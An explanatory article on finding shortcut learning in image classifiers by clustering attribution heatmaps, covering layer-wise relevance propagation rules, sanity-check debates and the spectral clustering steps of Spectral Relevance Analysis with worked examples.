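# Clustering attribution heatmaps to find what image classifiers have learned

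## Why one heatmap at a time does not show what a classifier has learned

An image classifier assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "horse" or "aeroplane". An attribution heatmap marks the pixels of one image that drove the classifier's decision. To find out what the classifier relies on more generally, researchers can compute heatmaps for many images, cluster similar ones, and look at a few examples from each group. In some groups, the classifier turns out to have recognised the images mainly by a copyright tag, a watermark or a padded border rather than by the object in the picture. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known version of this method, Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy).

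### How a good test score can hide a bad rule

Most image classifiers today are neural networks, which are functions with a very large number of adjustable weights. To train one, a developer collects and labels images, then runs a procedure that repeatedly compares the network's output with the label and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The label "fox" identifies the right answer for a photograph, but not which parts of the image matter, such as the ears and fur rather than the lawn. To check the result, the developer normally sets aside a random part of the collection before training and reports the test accuracy, which is the share of those held-out images that the network classifies correctly.

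When images are split at random into training and test sets, both sets share the same quirks. Suppose a developer wants to tell foxes from badgers and gathers 1,000 photographs of each. A picture agency that prints its logo in the bottom left corner supplied 900 of the fox photographs, and no badger photograph has a logo. The developer holds back 200 photographs of each animal for testing, so about 180 of the test foxes carry the logo. A classifier that answers "fox" whenever there is a logo and "badger" otherwise would get about 20 of the 400 test photographs wrong, the same error rate as a classifier that goes by the animal and errs once in twenty.

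| Rule | 400 test photographs | 400 new photographs without logos |
|---|---|---|
| Logo means fox | 380 right (95%) | 200 right (50%) |
| Shape of the animal | 380 right (95%) | 380 right (95%) |

The test score is the same to the last image. Only photographs from somewhere else, a wildlife camera for instance, separate the two rules.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example of this. A network was trained on images that showed stars only in the top right or bottom left, and moons only in the other two corners. It classified new images of the same kind easily, but did no better than chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned location. At least three rules fit the original images (shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller), and no test on images of the same kind can distinguish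 them. Geirhos and colleagues point out that collecting more data does not reliably help either, because large datasets have systematic biases too.

With photographs the effect is less complete but still large. Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, trained a small network on 300 pictures of cats and 300 of cars, after putting a white square of 5 by 5 pixels in the top left corner of every car picture. The network scored 98.0% on test images marked the same way, but only 63.0% on images without the squares. A second network, trained without the squares, scored 86.5% on the clean images and 83.5% on the marked ones, so anyone who chose between the two by their scores on the marked test set would have picked the wrong one. The first network's 63.0% is still somewhat better than chance, so it had presumably learned a little about cars as well.

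*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) describes a problem that nobody had planted in the data. The researchers merged 2,597 chest X-rays without COVID-19 from the US National Institutes of Health with 535 X-rays from a public GitHub collection, which held both COVID-19 and other cases. A classifier built on PubMedCLIP, a model already trained on a very large set of X-rays, reached 88.6% accuracy on the test set, averaged over the two classes. It got every image from the National Institutes of Health right, but on the GitHub images it reported COVID-19 in 40% of the cases that did not have it. Kauffmann and colleagues trace the errors to text annotations on the images. They could see the problem in the scores only because they knew each image's source, which many developers do not know.

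Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, point to simplicity bias to explain why a network would rely on the logo when the fox is also in the image. When several cues predict the label, training tends to favour the one that is easiest to fit, and a logo with a fixed shape and position is much easier to fit than an animal in any pose.

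### Clever Hans, shortcuts and artefacts

This kind of success is usually named after Clever Hans, a horse that tapped out the answers to sums with its hoof. Wilhelm von Osten, a mathematics teacher, showed Hans to German audiences in the early 1900s. A commission looked for trickery in 1904 and found none. In *Clever Hans* (1907), the psychologist Oskar Pfungst explained that the horse was responding to a slight upward jerk of the head, which questioners made without knowing it when the taps reached the right number. Hans gave the right answer 98% of the time when the questioner knew the number on a card, and 8% of the time when nobody present knew it. In trials with large blinders, Hans answered 89% of questions correctly when the questioner was in view and 6% when the questioner was out of sight. Ordinary performances would have kept seeming to confirm the horse's arithmetic, since the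 questioner nearly always knew the answer, so Pfungst had to arrange trials in which Hans did not get the cue.

In machine learning, a *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no proper connection with the class. *Clever Hans behaviour* means reaching correct answers through a shortcut. An *artefact* is a trace left by collecting or processing the images, such as a watermark, a source tag or a border, and it can serve as a shortcut. The agency's logo on the fox photographs is both an artefact and a shortcut.

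Many shortcuts are not artefacts. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses the example of a classifier for landbirds and waterbirds. Waterbirds spend more time in front of water, so the background predicts the label even in a flawless collection of photographs. A photographer's signature that happens to appear only on the waterbird pictures is an artefact, because it predicts the label only in that collection.

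Whether a connection is "proper" depends on what people want from the classifier. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes that if the task were to sort pictures by habitat, the water would be the relevant feature and the bird would be the distraction. Geirhos and colleagues write that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) likewise say that it depends on expert knowledge and on how people expect the model to behave. An algorithm that has only the model and the data therefore cannot decide which features are shortcuts, so a person has to find out what the classifier uses and object to it.

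### What a single map shows, and what it misses

A *relevance map*, or heatmap, scores every pixel of one image by how much it contributed to the classifier's output for a chosen class. An *attribution method* is any procedure that produces such maps from a trained model and an input. Many of these methods also give negative scores to pixels that counted against the class. The scores can be laid over the image in colour to show where the evidence was.

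Individual heatmaps can reveal that a classifier relies on an irrelevant feature. Delzer and Bender trained a classifier to separate smiling from unsmiling faces after adding a watermark to every picture. The watermark was usually bolder on the smiling faces. In the map of one unsmiling face, the mouth correctly counted towards "not smiling", but the bold watermark counted against it. Lapuschkin and colleagues found from individual maps alone that one of their classifiers recognised some horses by a source tag in the corner of the photograph.

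A heatmap can reveal that a classifier relies on a logo only if the image contains the logo. The same classifier can produce a sensible map for a picture without one, which is why Delzer and Bender say that a handful of good-looking maps cannot rule out such reliance. The horse tag was on about a fifth of the horse images, so someone who opens ten horse maps at random has roughly an 11% chance of seeing no tag, which is tolerable. If the artefact is on one image in a hundred, ten random maps will include no example about 90% of the time, and it takes some 300 maps to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

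Maps of images that lack the artefact sometimes reveal it, but the evidence is somewhat mixed. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a model that relied on a red patch in its training images. When the model labelled a sheep without the patch as a cow, the attribution method Grad-CAM gave no sign of the patch. Birchfield got nearly the opposite result with the same method. On clean images, the brightest point of the map still fell in the empty corner 92% of the time (56% for a simpler method). This is probably because every car in the training set had its white square in that corner, so an empty corner was evidence for "cat". An artefact that appears on only a fraction of a class's images leaves no such trace, because its absence is only weak evidence about the class.

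Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, measured this more systematically. They trained some models to rely on a planted text tag and others not to, then compared the two kinds of model's maps on images without the tag. The similarity was between 0.32 and 0.42 for three attribution methods and between 0.64 and 0.75 for a fourth, on a scale where 0.2 to 0.4 is weak and 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate. The maps therefore differed, and by a fair amount for three of the four methods. They still conclude that the maps do not reveal the tag, which seems right for practical purposes, because someone auditing a classifier has no version free of the flaw to compare it with and so cannot see that the maps differ.

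The number of heatmaps is also a problem. Lapuschkin and colleagues, who worked with a collection of about 10,000 images, call the study of individual heatmaps by experts laborious and costly. At five seconds per map, a million maps would take about 1,400 hours, and the viewer would have to stay equally alert throughout.

A viewer can also look at a heatmap that shows an artefact and not notice it. Anders and colleagues describe an investigator bias, in which success depends on the viewer's perception and knowledge of the field, so people tend to find the kind of thing they already had in mind. For example, Lapuschkin and colleagues looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes of their photograph collection and missed that the network used the padded borders of aeroplane pictures, which clustering later revealed.

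Adebayo and colleagues also tested viewers directly. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, how readily they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some of the classifiers were faulty because they relied on a planted signal. Among people who had not been warned about such signals, those who saw heatmaps gave the sound classifiers a median of 4 and the faulty ones a median of 3, while those who saw only predictions gave both a 4. The heatmaps lowered ratings of the faulty classifiers, but only to the middle of the scale. A warning did not help the people with heatmaps, whose median for the faulty classifiers stayed at 3, and this complicates the explanation based on expectations. The median fell to 2 only among people who had both the warning and a tool for measuring the influence of a named feature.

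The same experiments also showed the opposite error, with maps often highlighting the tag even for models that did not rely on it. A bright patch over a watermark is therefore a good reason to run a further test, but it does not establish that the model relies on the watermark.

### Why the average map is no better

Averaging all the heatmaps of a class is quicker than inspecting each one, but it can hide what a neural network has learned, because the network can use different features for different images. Averaging would work for a linear classifier, which gives each feature the same weight in every image. In Lapuschkin and colleagues' ship example, the main evidence for "ship" was the wheelhouse in one picture and the sails or the bow in others. The average of the maps highlights the centre of the image, where photographers tend to place ships, and does not show that the classifier relied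 on wheelhouses or sails.

A *decision strategy* is a way of reaching a class that the classifier uses on many images and that appears as a recurring pattern in their relevance maps. Averaging the maps mixes the strategies together and obscures the rare ones most. Suppose that only 5% of the fox photographs had a logo, spread evenly over the four corners, and that all the relevance in those photographs fell on the logo. If every map has the same total relevance, each corner gets just over 1% of the relevance in the average map, which is too little to notice. Negative scores make the problem worse, since a region that counts for the class in some images and against it in others can average out to almost nothing.

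### Between one image and the whole model

Researchers call a relevance map a *local* explanation because it accounts for a single decision. A *global* explanation describes how the model behaves over a whole dataset. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) gives testing with concept activation vectors as an example. This method measures how strongly a concept, such as dead tissue or the form of the glands, influences a model's predictions about tissue images. A tool of this kind helped the forewarned participants in the dog-breed study.

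To run such a test, the user has to supply images with the feature and images without it, which someone who has never thought of the agency's logo will not do. Anders and colleagues' main objection to global methods is that these methods measure the effect of features known in advance and so cannot find an unknown one. As stated, the objection is too broad, because (as they also mention) some global methods synthesise an image that strongly excites a part of the network, and these need no named feature. A synthetic fox with something like a logo in the corner might well make a developer suspicious, but it would not show which photographs the classifier had decided by the logo, or how many.

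Clustering groups the relevance maps of all the fox photographs by similarity, without needing a list of features to test. If the classifier uses the logo where there is one and the animal otherwise, the maps with a bright corner should form one group and the maps with a bright animal another. A person can then look at five maps from each group instead of a thousand maps. A small group stays visible, whereas averaging all the maps would hide it, and each photograph's group shows which strategy the classifier used for it. Anders and colleagues describe SpRAy as an attempt to bridge local and global explanation in this way. They also note that in the original procedure someone still has to look through the groups of every class, and a large collection can have hundreds of classes.

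## Computing relevance maps and preparing them for comparison

Grouping the fox photographs by how the classifier reached its decisions requires a relevance map for each photograph, with all the maps in the same form. Lapuschkin and colleagues computed theirs with *layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP), an attribution method that passes the output score back through the classifier, layer by layer, to the pixels. Other attribution methods can replace LRP, but the choice affects which photographs are grouped together.

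### Passing the score back through the network

A neural network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the units below it by its weights and adds up the products. In the most common design, it outputs the sum if positive and zero otherwise (called ReLU). In the forward pass, pixel values enter at the bottom, each layer computes its outputs from the layer below, and the top layer gives one score per class.

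LRP then works in the opposite direction. It takes the score of one class, say "fox", as the relevance of the top unit. Each unit splits its relevance among the units below in proportion to what they contributed to its sum:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ

Here Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j, and zᵢⱼ is how much unit i in the layer below contributed to unit j, usually the output of i times the connecting weight. The sum over k adds up all the contributions to j. A lower unit normally feeds several upper ones, so the sum over j adds up the shares of their relevance that it receives.

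In a small example network, the inputs are x1 = 3 and x2 = 1. One hidden unit computes h1 = x1 + x2 = 4, the other computes h2 = 2·x2 = 2, and the output adds them to give 6. In the backward pass, the output's relevance of 6 is split according to these contributions, with 4 going to h1 and 2 to h2. Three quarters of h1 came from x1, so 3 of its relevance goes to x1 and 1 to x2. All of h2 came from x2, so its relevance of 2 goes to x2. Both inputs end up with a relevance of 3.

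The total relevance is 6 at every layer, because each unit's shares add up to one. Because of this *conservation property*, a relevance of 3 is half of the output score, and a user can add up the scores over any region of an image. The sum over the corner with the logo is the part of the "fox" score that LRP assigns to that corner. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that computing a map takes only one forward and one backward pass, which matters when computing maps for every image in a large collection.

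### Why different layers get different rules

The basic rule works badly when contributions cancel. Suppose a unit receives +10 from input A and −9 from input B, so its sum is 1, and its relevance is also 1. The basic rule assigns relevance of 10 to A and −9 to B, both much larger in magnitude than the unit's own relevance. Many such cancellations in a deep network make the map noisy, so LRP's developers proposed several alternatives.

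| Rule | Relevance of A (+10) | Relevance of B (−9) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 10 | −9 | 1 |
| Epsilon, with ε = 1 | 5 | −4.5 | 0.5 |
| Gamma, with γ = 1 | 1.82 | −0.82 | 1 |
| Alpha-beta, with α = 2 and β = 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| z-plus | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The *epsilon rule* adds a small number ε to the magnitude of the denominator, so a unit whose contributions nearly cancel passes on less relevance. Some relevance is lost, so conservation holds only approximately. The *gamma rule* multiplies every positive weight by 1 + γ before computing the shares, which favours positive contributions. The *alpha-beta rule* distributes α times the relevance over the positive contributions and −β times the relevance over the negative ones, where α − β = 1. With α = 1 and β = 0, it becomes the *z-plus rule*, which ignores negative contributions. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2022)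 notes that the gamma rule approaches z-plus as γ grows.

Pixels need their own rule because a black pixel often has the value zero. Its value times any weight is then zero, so the basic rule gives it no relevance, however much the darkness mattered. Lapuschkin and colleagues met this problem with the black backgrounds of Atari games. The *z-B rule* instead measures each pixel's contribution against the lowest it could have made. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) gives the rule as replacing zᵢⱼ with zᵢⱼ − lᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ − hᵢwᵢⱼ⁻, where lᵢ and hᵢ are the lowest and highest values pixel i can take, and w⁺ and w⁻ are the positive and negative parts of the weight. With values from 0 to 1 and a weight of −2, a black pixel contributes 0 under the basic rule and a white one −2. Under z-B the black pixel contributes 2 and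 the white one 0, so the black pixel can now receive relevance.

Anders and colleagues use the epsilon rule near the output, gamma in the middle and z-B near the pixels. It makes sense to keep negative contributions near the output because they help to tell classes apart (a striped face may count for "badger" and against "fox"). Most of the layers further down are convolutional, which means they apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. Anders and colleagues consider gamma's preference for positive contributions particularly robust in those layers.

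Practice varies, though. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) describes a recommended mixture of the basic rule in the fully connected layers at the top and alpha-beta in the convolutional layers. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) mentions z-plus in every hidden layer as a simpler default, since it has no setting to tune. Lapuschkin and colleagues applied alpha-beta with α = 2 and β = 1 throughout their neural network. Their other classifier, which recognised horses by a source tag, used numerical summaries of small patches rather than a neural network. They spread each patch's relevance evenly over its pixels, so this classifier's maps are visibly coarser.

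### What other attribution methods measure

The simplest alternative is the gradient, which measures how much the score would change if a pixel changed slightly. In the small network above, the output equals x1 + 3·x2, so the gradient is 1 for x1 and 3 for x2. LRP gave both inputs the same relevance because x1 had a smaller effect per unit but a larger value. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives 3 for both, matching LRP. For ReLU networks without added constants, the basic LRP rule always agrees with gradient times input.

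Lapuschkin and colleagues compared the two kinds of map on a network that plays the Atari game Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. LRP put relevance on the ball and, later in training, also on the tunnel the network had learned to dig through the bricks. The gradient was strongest around the ball rather than on it, where a ball would have changed the output most, and it did not respond to the tunnel. A gradient map is less useful for finding a logo that is in the picture, because it shows where a logo would have made a difference.

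*Integrated Gradients* averages the gradients along a path from a baseline image, usually a black one, to the actual image, and multiplies the average by the difference between the two images. The scores add up to the difference between the classifier's outputs for the two images. A pixel that equals the baseline always scores zero, so with a black baseline, a black padded border scores zero even if the classifier depends on it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists the baseline among the hidden choices that a researcher has to report before anyone can interpret an attribution.

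*Grad-CAM* uses the last convolutional layer, which represents how strongly each feature is present at each position on a coarse grid. It weights each feature by its average gradient, adds up the weighted features at each position, and sets negative sums to zero. In ResNet-50, a widely used network, the grid is only 7 by 7, so each position covers a square of about 32 by 32 pixels in a standard input image.

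Some of these differences matter more for clustering than for a human viewer, because clustering compares maps with one another. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, so the gradient maps of two foxes that the classifier recognised by the same logo can differ at almost every pixel. SmoothGrad, described in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), reduces the noise by averaging the maps of many slightly altered copies of the image. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) argues that LRP achieves a similar smoothing in a single backward pass. Integrated Gradients also tends to give very fine-grained maps, while LRP tends to group relevance on features, according to *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023). Integrated Gradients also needs more computation, because with 50 steps along the path,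 every image needs 50 gradients.

Grad-CAM maps are smooth and contain few values, which suits clustering. But their grid is coarse, so a small logo and a paw next to it can fall into the same cell. The maps also leave out evidence against the class, so two strategies that differ only in what counted against "fox" would look the same.

### Making the maps comparable

The user must first decide which class's score to explain. Anders and colleagues take all the images of one class and explain the score for that class, even for images that the classifier got wrong. Some software can instead explain the highest-scoring class, as JuliaHub's documentation describes. Fox photographs that the classifier mistook for badgers would then get "badger" maps and probably form their own group. Both choices are reasonable, but mixing them up would make a cluster of errors look like a decision strategy. Users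 normally explain the raw score rather than the probability computed from it, because the probability also depends on the scores of all other classes.

Some features raise the scores of many classes at once. *EVO-LRP* (2025) subtracts a map for all classes together from the map for a single class, which removes shared background and leaves what is specific to that class. This seems sensible for finding shortcuts, though it would also hide an artefact that the classifier uses for every class.

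A colour image has three values per pixel, and so does its relevance map. Lapuschkin and colleagues add the three relevances at each pixel, which preserves the map's total relevance. However, a positive score for red and an equal negative score for blue then cancel out, so a user who suspects a colour shortcut might prefer to keep the channels separate. With gradients, researchers often discard the sign when they combine the channels, by adding absolute values or taking the length of the three-number vector.

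The maps also need a common size. Lapuschkin and colleagues divided each map into a regular 20 by 20 grid and summed the relevance within each cell. For their network, whose inputs were 227 by 227 pixels in three colours, this reduced about 155,000 numbers to 400. Summing is safer than keeping every eleventh pixel, which could miss a thin line of text. They report that grids of 5 by 5, 10 by 10 and 50 by 50 gave qualitatively the same results, so the exact size does not seem to matter much, at least for the artefacts in that collection.

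Finally, most users will want to normalise the maps. The relevance values in an LRP map sum to the output score, so a fox image that scores 12 gets a map four times as strong as one that scores 3, even if the pattern is identical. Without normalisation, clustering could group maps by the classifier's confidence instead of its strategy. Dividing each map by its total is risky because positive and negative relevance can nearly cancel, leaving a small divisor that inflates every value. Lapuschkin and colleagues divided their Atari maps by the largest absolute relevance value, which avoids this problem but lets a single extreme pixel set the scale.

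To limit such outliers, *EVO-LRP* caps the top and bottom 1% of scores. In a map of 227 by 227 pixels, 1% is about 515 pixels, or a square of 23 by 23. A small logo could fit inside that square, and capping would then reduce its relevance to that of the brightest parts of the fox.

### Fixed artefacts and moving objects

After these steps, each map is a list of numbers, and the usual way to compare two maps is cell by cell. This makes strategies that rely on a fixed part of the image much easier to find than those that rely on an object whose position varies. Suppose each map has a relevance of 1 in one cell and 0 everywhere else. Two photographs classified by a logo in the bottom left corner then have identical maps, at a distance of 0. If two photographs are classified by the fox, but the fox is in different cells, their maps are at a distance of √2, or about 1.41, which is also the distance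 between a fox map and a logo map.

Maps of artefacts with a fixed place therefore form tight groups, while maps of the object itself scatter or group by the object's position in the photograph. A coarser grid helps a little, because an animal that moves by a few pixels stays in the same cell. The problem applies to artefacts too. A logo that may appear in any of the four corners will probably produce four small groups rather than one. Lapuschkin and colleagues found two groups of horse photographs with the same kind of source tag, one of upright and one of wide images, presumably because the tag falls in different cells when both shapes are fitted to the same grid. Attributions computed inside the network avoid part of this problem, because a unit there can respond to a logo wherever it appears.

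### Do the maps depend on the classifier?

Clustering can find a classifier's decision strategies only if the relevance maps depend on what the classifier does. Maps that only traced the contents of each photograph would also form clusters, but these would be based on similarities between the photographs.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in 2018 by replacing the weights of a trained network with random numbers, starting at the top layer and working down, and recomputing the maps at every stage. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but the maps from Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values during the backward pass, stayed almost the same. The researchers also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them. Guided Backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit, although the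 labels were unrelated to the digits.

With Integrated Gradients, whether the maps seemed to change when the researchers randomised the classifier's layers depended on how they compared the maps. A bird was still recognisable after they had randomised several blocks of layers, and the scores stayed correlated with the originals if they ignored the signs. When they included the signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Taking absolute values before clustering therefore discards the signs, which are the part of the map that depends most on the classifier.

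*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) shows LRP maps in which a bird's structure also survives several rounds of randomisation. Adebayo and colleagues had not run LRP. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) explained why this happens with the z-plus rule. Under that rule every share is zero or positive, so each layer mixes the relevance it receives, and after enough mixing, where the relevance started hardly matters.

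A small example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose every layer has two units. The left unit always sends 70% of its relevance to the left unit below and 30% to the right one, while the right unit sends 40% to the left and 60% to the right. If all the relevance starts on the left, the left unit holds 70% after one layer, 61% after two and 58% after three. If it all starts on the right, the left unit holds 40%, then 52%, then 56%. The choice of class only determines where the relevance starts, so in a deep network the "fox" and "badger" maps can be nearly identical.

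Sixt and colleagues confirmed this on 200 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. Under the affected rules, the maps for the correct class and a random class had a similarity very close to 1, where 1 means identical. For other methods, the similarity was between 0.4 and 0.8. The affected rules included the alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1, which Lapuschkin and colleagues had used for their network. The basic rule was unaffected, as was DeepLIFT, a related method in which negative and positive scores can influence each other.

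Mixing rules helped only partly. Using the basic rule at the top of VGG-16 made the maps change under randomisation, but only by brightening or dimming whole regions, and in ResNet-50 the problem remained. Subtracting the map of the competing classes did not remove the underlying cause either. However, the mixtures that Sixt and colleagues tested used alpha-beta in the convolutional layers, whereas Anders and colleagues use the gamma rule. A moderate γ keeps some negative contributions, so the mathematical argument does not directly apply, but a very large γ would cause the same problem.

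Another objection is that someone can deliberately make the maps misleading. Anders and colleagues cite work showing that a model can be altered so that its maps show almost anything while its predictions stay the same. Sixt and colleagues mention a slight change to a network's architecture that produced arbitrary Grad-CAM maps, and a biased classifier built to hide its bias from two methods that only query the model from outside. This is a serious problem for auditors when a model's supplier has a reason to hide its flaws. It matters much less to developers checking their own classifier for accidental shortcuts, unless their training procedure rewards good-looking maps.

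### The defence of LRP

Several of LRP's developers replied in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022). They accept that a map should change when the weights do, but object to ranking methods by how much it changes. A method that returned pure noise would get the best score, because two maps of pure noise don't resemble each other. Gradient maps are noisy too, which raises their score.

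They also argue that randomising the upper layers changes less than one might expect, because features that strongly excite the intact lower layers still tend to dominate the output. By their formula, if every activation in one group is at least five times as large as any in another group of the same size, the weaker group has at most about a 6% chance of outweighing a positive contribution from the stronger group after randomisation. In networks like ResNet, connections that skip a layer also carry much of the signal past the randomised part. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer of ResNet-34, the class scores stayed clearly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map should have stayed similar too.

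Evidence for LRP comes from an experiment that measured how far the class score fell when the 30 regions with the highest relevance in each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures were replaced with blurred copies. The score fell substantially further with several versions of LRP than with gradients, gradient times input or Integrated Gradients, which suggests that LRP found regions that mattered more.

This is good evidence that LRP finds important regions, but it does not fully answer Sixt and colleagues' criticism. Guided Backpropagation also did well in the test, although its maps barely depend on the upper layers. Most ImageNet pictures show one main object, so a map that simply highlights that object will pass. The covering test would be more convincing on pictures with two objects, where the map has to highlight the one that belongs to the chosen class.

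*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) built tasks of roughly this kind, with several objects in an image and only one that determined the label. Both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object, and both gave visibly different maps for an untrained network. The results of the original checks therefore depend on the task as well as on the method. Lapuschkin and colleagues found similar evidence with horse photographs. When they cut the source tag out of a picture, neither the neural network's map nor its prediction changed. A method that traced every sharp edge should have highlighted the tag, even with the alpha-beta rule they used.

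Zheng and colleagues' explanation draws on both sides. They prove that in a random network with one hidden layer and enough units, removing the negative terms during the backward pass yields a map that approximates the input image. They argue that such maps show which input information the network uses rather than how much each pixel contributed. That would explain why the maps look sensible even for damaged networks and can still reveal a shortcut. A cluster of maps with a bright corner may therefore be a group of images with something conspicuous in that corner, and one would still have to measure how it affects the "fox" score.

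There is less evidence for vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches and have replaced convolutional networks in many uses. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) repeated the randomisation check on a transformer designed to be interpretable and found that its maps changed a great deal. But those maps come from the model's special design, so the result is weak evidence about LRP on an ordinary transformer. The theoretical justification for the standard LRP rules is based on ReLU networks.

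Before clustering, one can check for the problem that Sixt and colleagues describe by computing both the "fox" and the "badger" map of each fox photograph, which takes one extra backward pass per image. If the two maps are nearly the same across a few dozen photographs, the clusters will mostly reflect what is in the pictures, and it would be better to change the propagation rules first.

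## Spectral clustering of relevance maps, step by step

Once the relevance maps of the fox photographs have the same size and scale, the next job is to sort them into groups. Spectral Relevance Analysis uses *spectral clustering*, which links each map to the maps most like it and then looks for sets of maps with few links to the rest. Lapuschkin and colleagues apply it to one class at a time. In full, the procedure is:

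1. Compute a relevance map for every image of the class.
2. Shrink the maps to a common size.
3. Build a similarity graph by linking each map to its nearest neighbours.
4. Compute the graph's Laplacian, a matrix that records the links.
5. Find the smallest eigenvalues of the Laplacian and their eigenvectors. The eigenvectors give each map a short list of coordinates, its *spectral embedding*.
6. Look for a large jump between successive eigenvalues, the *eigengap*, to estimate the number of groups.
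7. Assign the maps to clusters by running a standard algorithm, such as k-means or DBSCAN, on their coordinates.
8. Draw the maps as points on a plane with t-SNE or UMAP, and look at examples from each group.

Anders and colleagues later added DBSCAN and UMAP as options, along with a separability score that ranks classes by how cleanly their maps fall into clusters.

### Linking similar maps

A graph is a set of points with links between some of them. In a similarity graph, each point is a relevance map, and each link has a weight that increases with the similarity between its two maps. To illustrate the calculation, suppose there are six maps, each containing only two numbers: the share of relevance on the animal and the share on the corner with the logo.

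| Map | Animal | Corner |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| C | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| D | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| E | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| F | 0.17 | 0.83 |

A, B and C are at most 0.06 apart, and each is at least 0.93 from each of D, E and F. If each map links to its two nearest neighbours, A, B and C form one triangle and D, E and F another, with no link between the triangles.

In real data, an unusual map still has nearest neighbours, but it may not be among theirs. Lapuschkin and colleagues link two maps if either is among the other's nearest neighbours, and give every link a weight of 1. They follow *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (von Luxburg, 2007), which also describes a stricter rule that requires each to be among the other's nearest neighbours. The stricter rule can leave an unusual map with no links.

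Links can also have graded weights. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, which gives two maps at distance d a weight of exp(−d²/2σ²). The width σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. With σ = 0.2, the link between B and C has a weight of 0.96, and a link between A and D would have a weight of about 0.000005. With σ = 1, these weights become 0.998 and 0.61, so the graph treats the two kinds of map as fairly similar.

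Some users apply the Gaussian kernel to every pair of maps instead of choosing neighbours. Erb (2026), in *Spectral clustering*, notes that this produces n(n−1)/2 links for n maps, which makes the later matrix calculations expensive. For 1,000 fox maps that is 499,500 links, whereas seven neighbours each give at most 7,000. Others combine the two methods by linking only near neighbours and weighting those links with the kernel. Lapuschkin and colleagues report that using Euclidean distances between neighbours as weights changed the eigenvalues only slightly. (Presumably they first converted the distances into similarities, since otherwise the least similar neighbours would have had the strongest links.)

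### The Laplacian

The *degree* of a map is the total weight of its links. If W is the table of link weights and D is a table with the degrees on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the graph Laplacian is

L = D − W

Lapuschkin and colleagues use a normalised version,

L_sym = I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2)

where I has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In practice this means that each diagonal entry is 1, and the entry for a linked pair i and j is −wᵢⱼ/√(dᵢdⱼ). Doubling every weight would double the eigenvalues of L but leave those of L_sym unchanged. Lapuschkin and colleagues chose the normalised version because it allows meaningful comparisons between classes with different numbers of images.

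In the triangle of A, B and C, every weight is 1 and every degree is 2, so the normalised Laplacian is:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| B | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

An *eigenvector* of a matrix is a list of numbers that keeps its proportions when the matrix multiplies it, and the *eigenvalue* is the factor by which it grows or shrinks. Multiplying this matrix by (1, 1, 1) gives (0, 0, 0), because each row sums to zero, so (1, 1, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0. Multiplying it by (1, −1, 0) gives (1.5, −1.5, 0), so (1, −1, 0) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1.5. A third eigenvector, (1, 1, −2), also has eigenvalue 1.5.

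The second triangle has the same three eigenvalues. The two triangles share no links, so the whole graph's eigenvalues are the two sets combined: 0, 0, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.5.

### Why near-zero eigenvalues count groups

There are two zeros because there are two separate groups, and this holds for any similarity graph. To see why, give every map i a number fᵢ. Von Luxburg shows that the Laplacian L turns these numbers into a measure of how much they differ across links:

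fᵀLf = Σ wᵢⱼ(fᵢ − fⱼ)²

where the sum takes each link once. For an eigenvector of length 1, this sum equals the eigenvalue. No term can be negative, so an eigenvalue of zero requires every pair of linked maps to have the same number. The number then has to stay the same along any chain of links, and therefore throughout each connected part of the graph. It can still differ between parts, since no link joins them. Each connected part therefore adds exactly one independent way to reach zero, and the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of separate parts. The eigenvectors of L_sym have slightly different entries, because they also depend on the degrees, but the count is the same.

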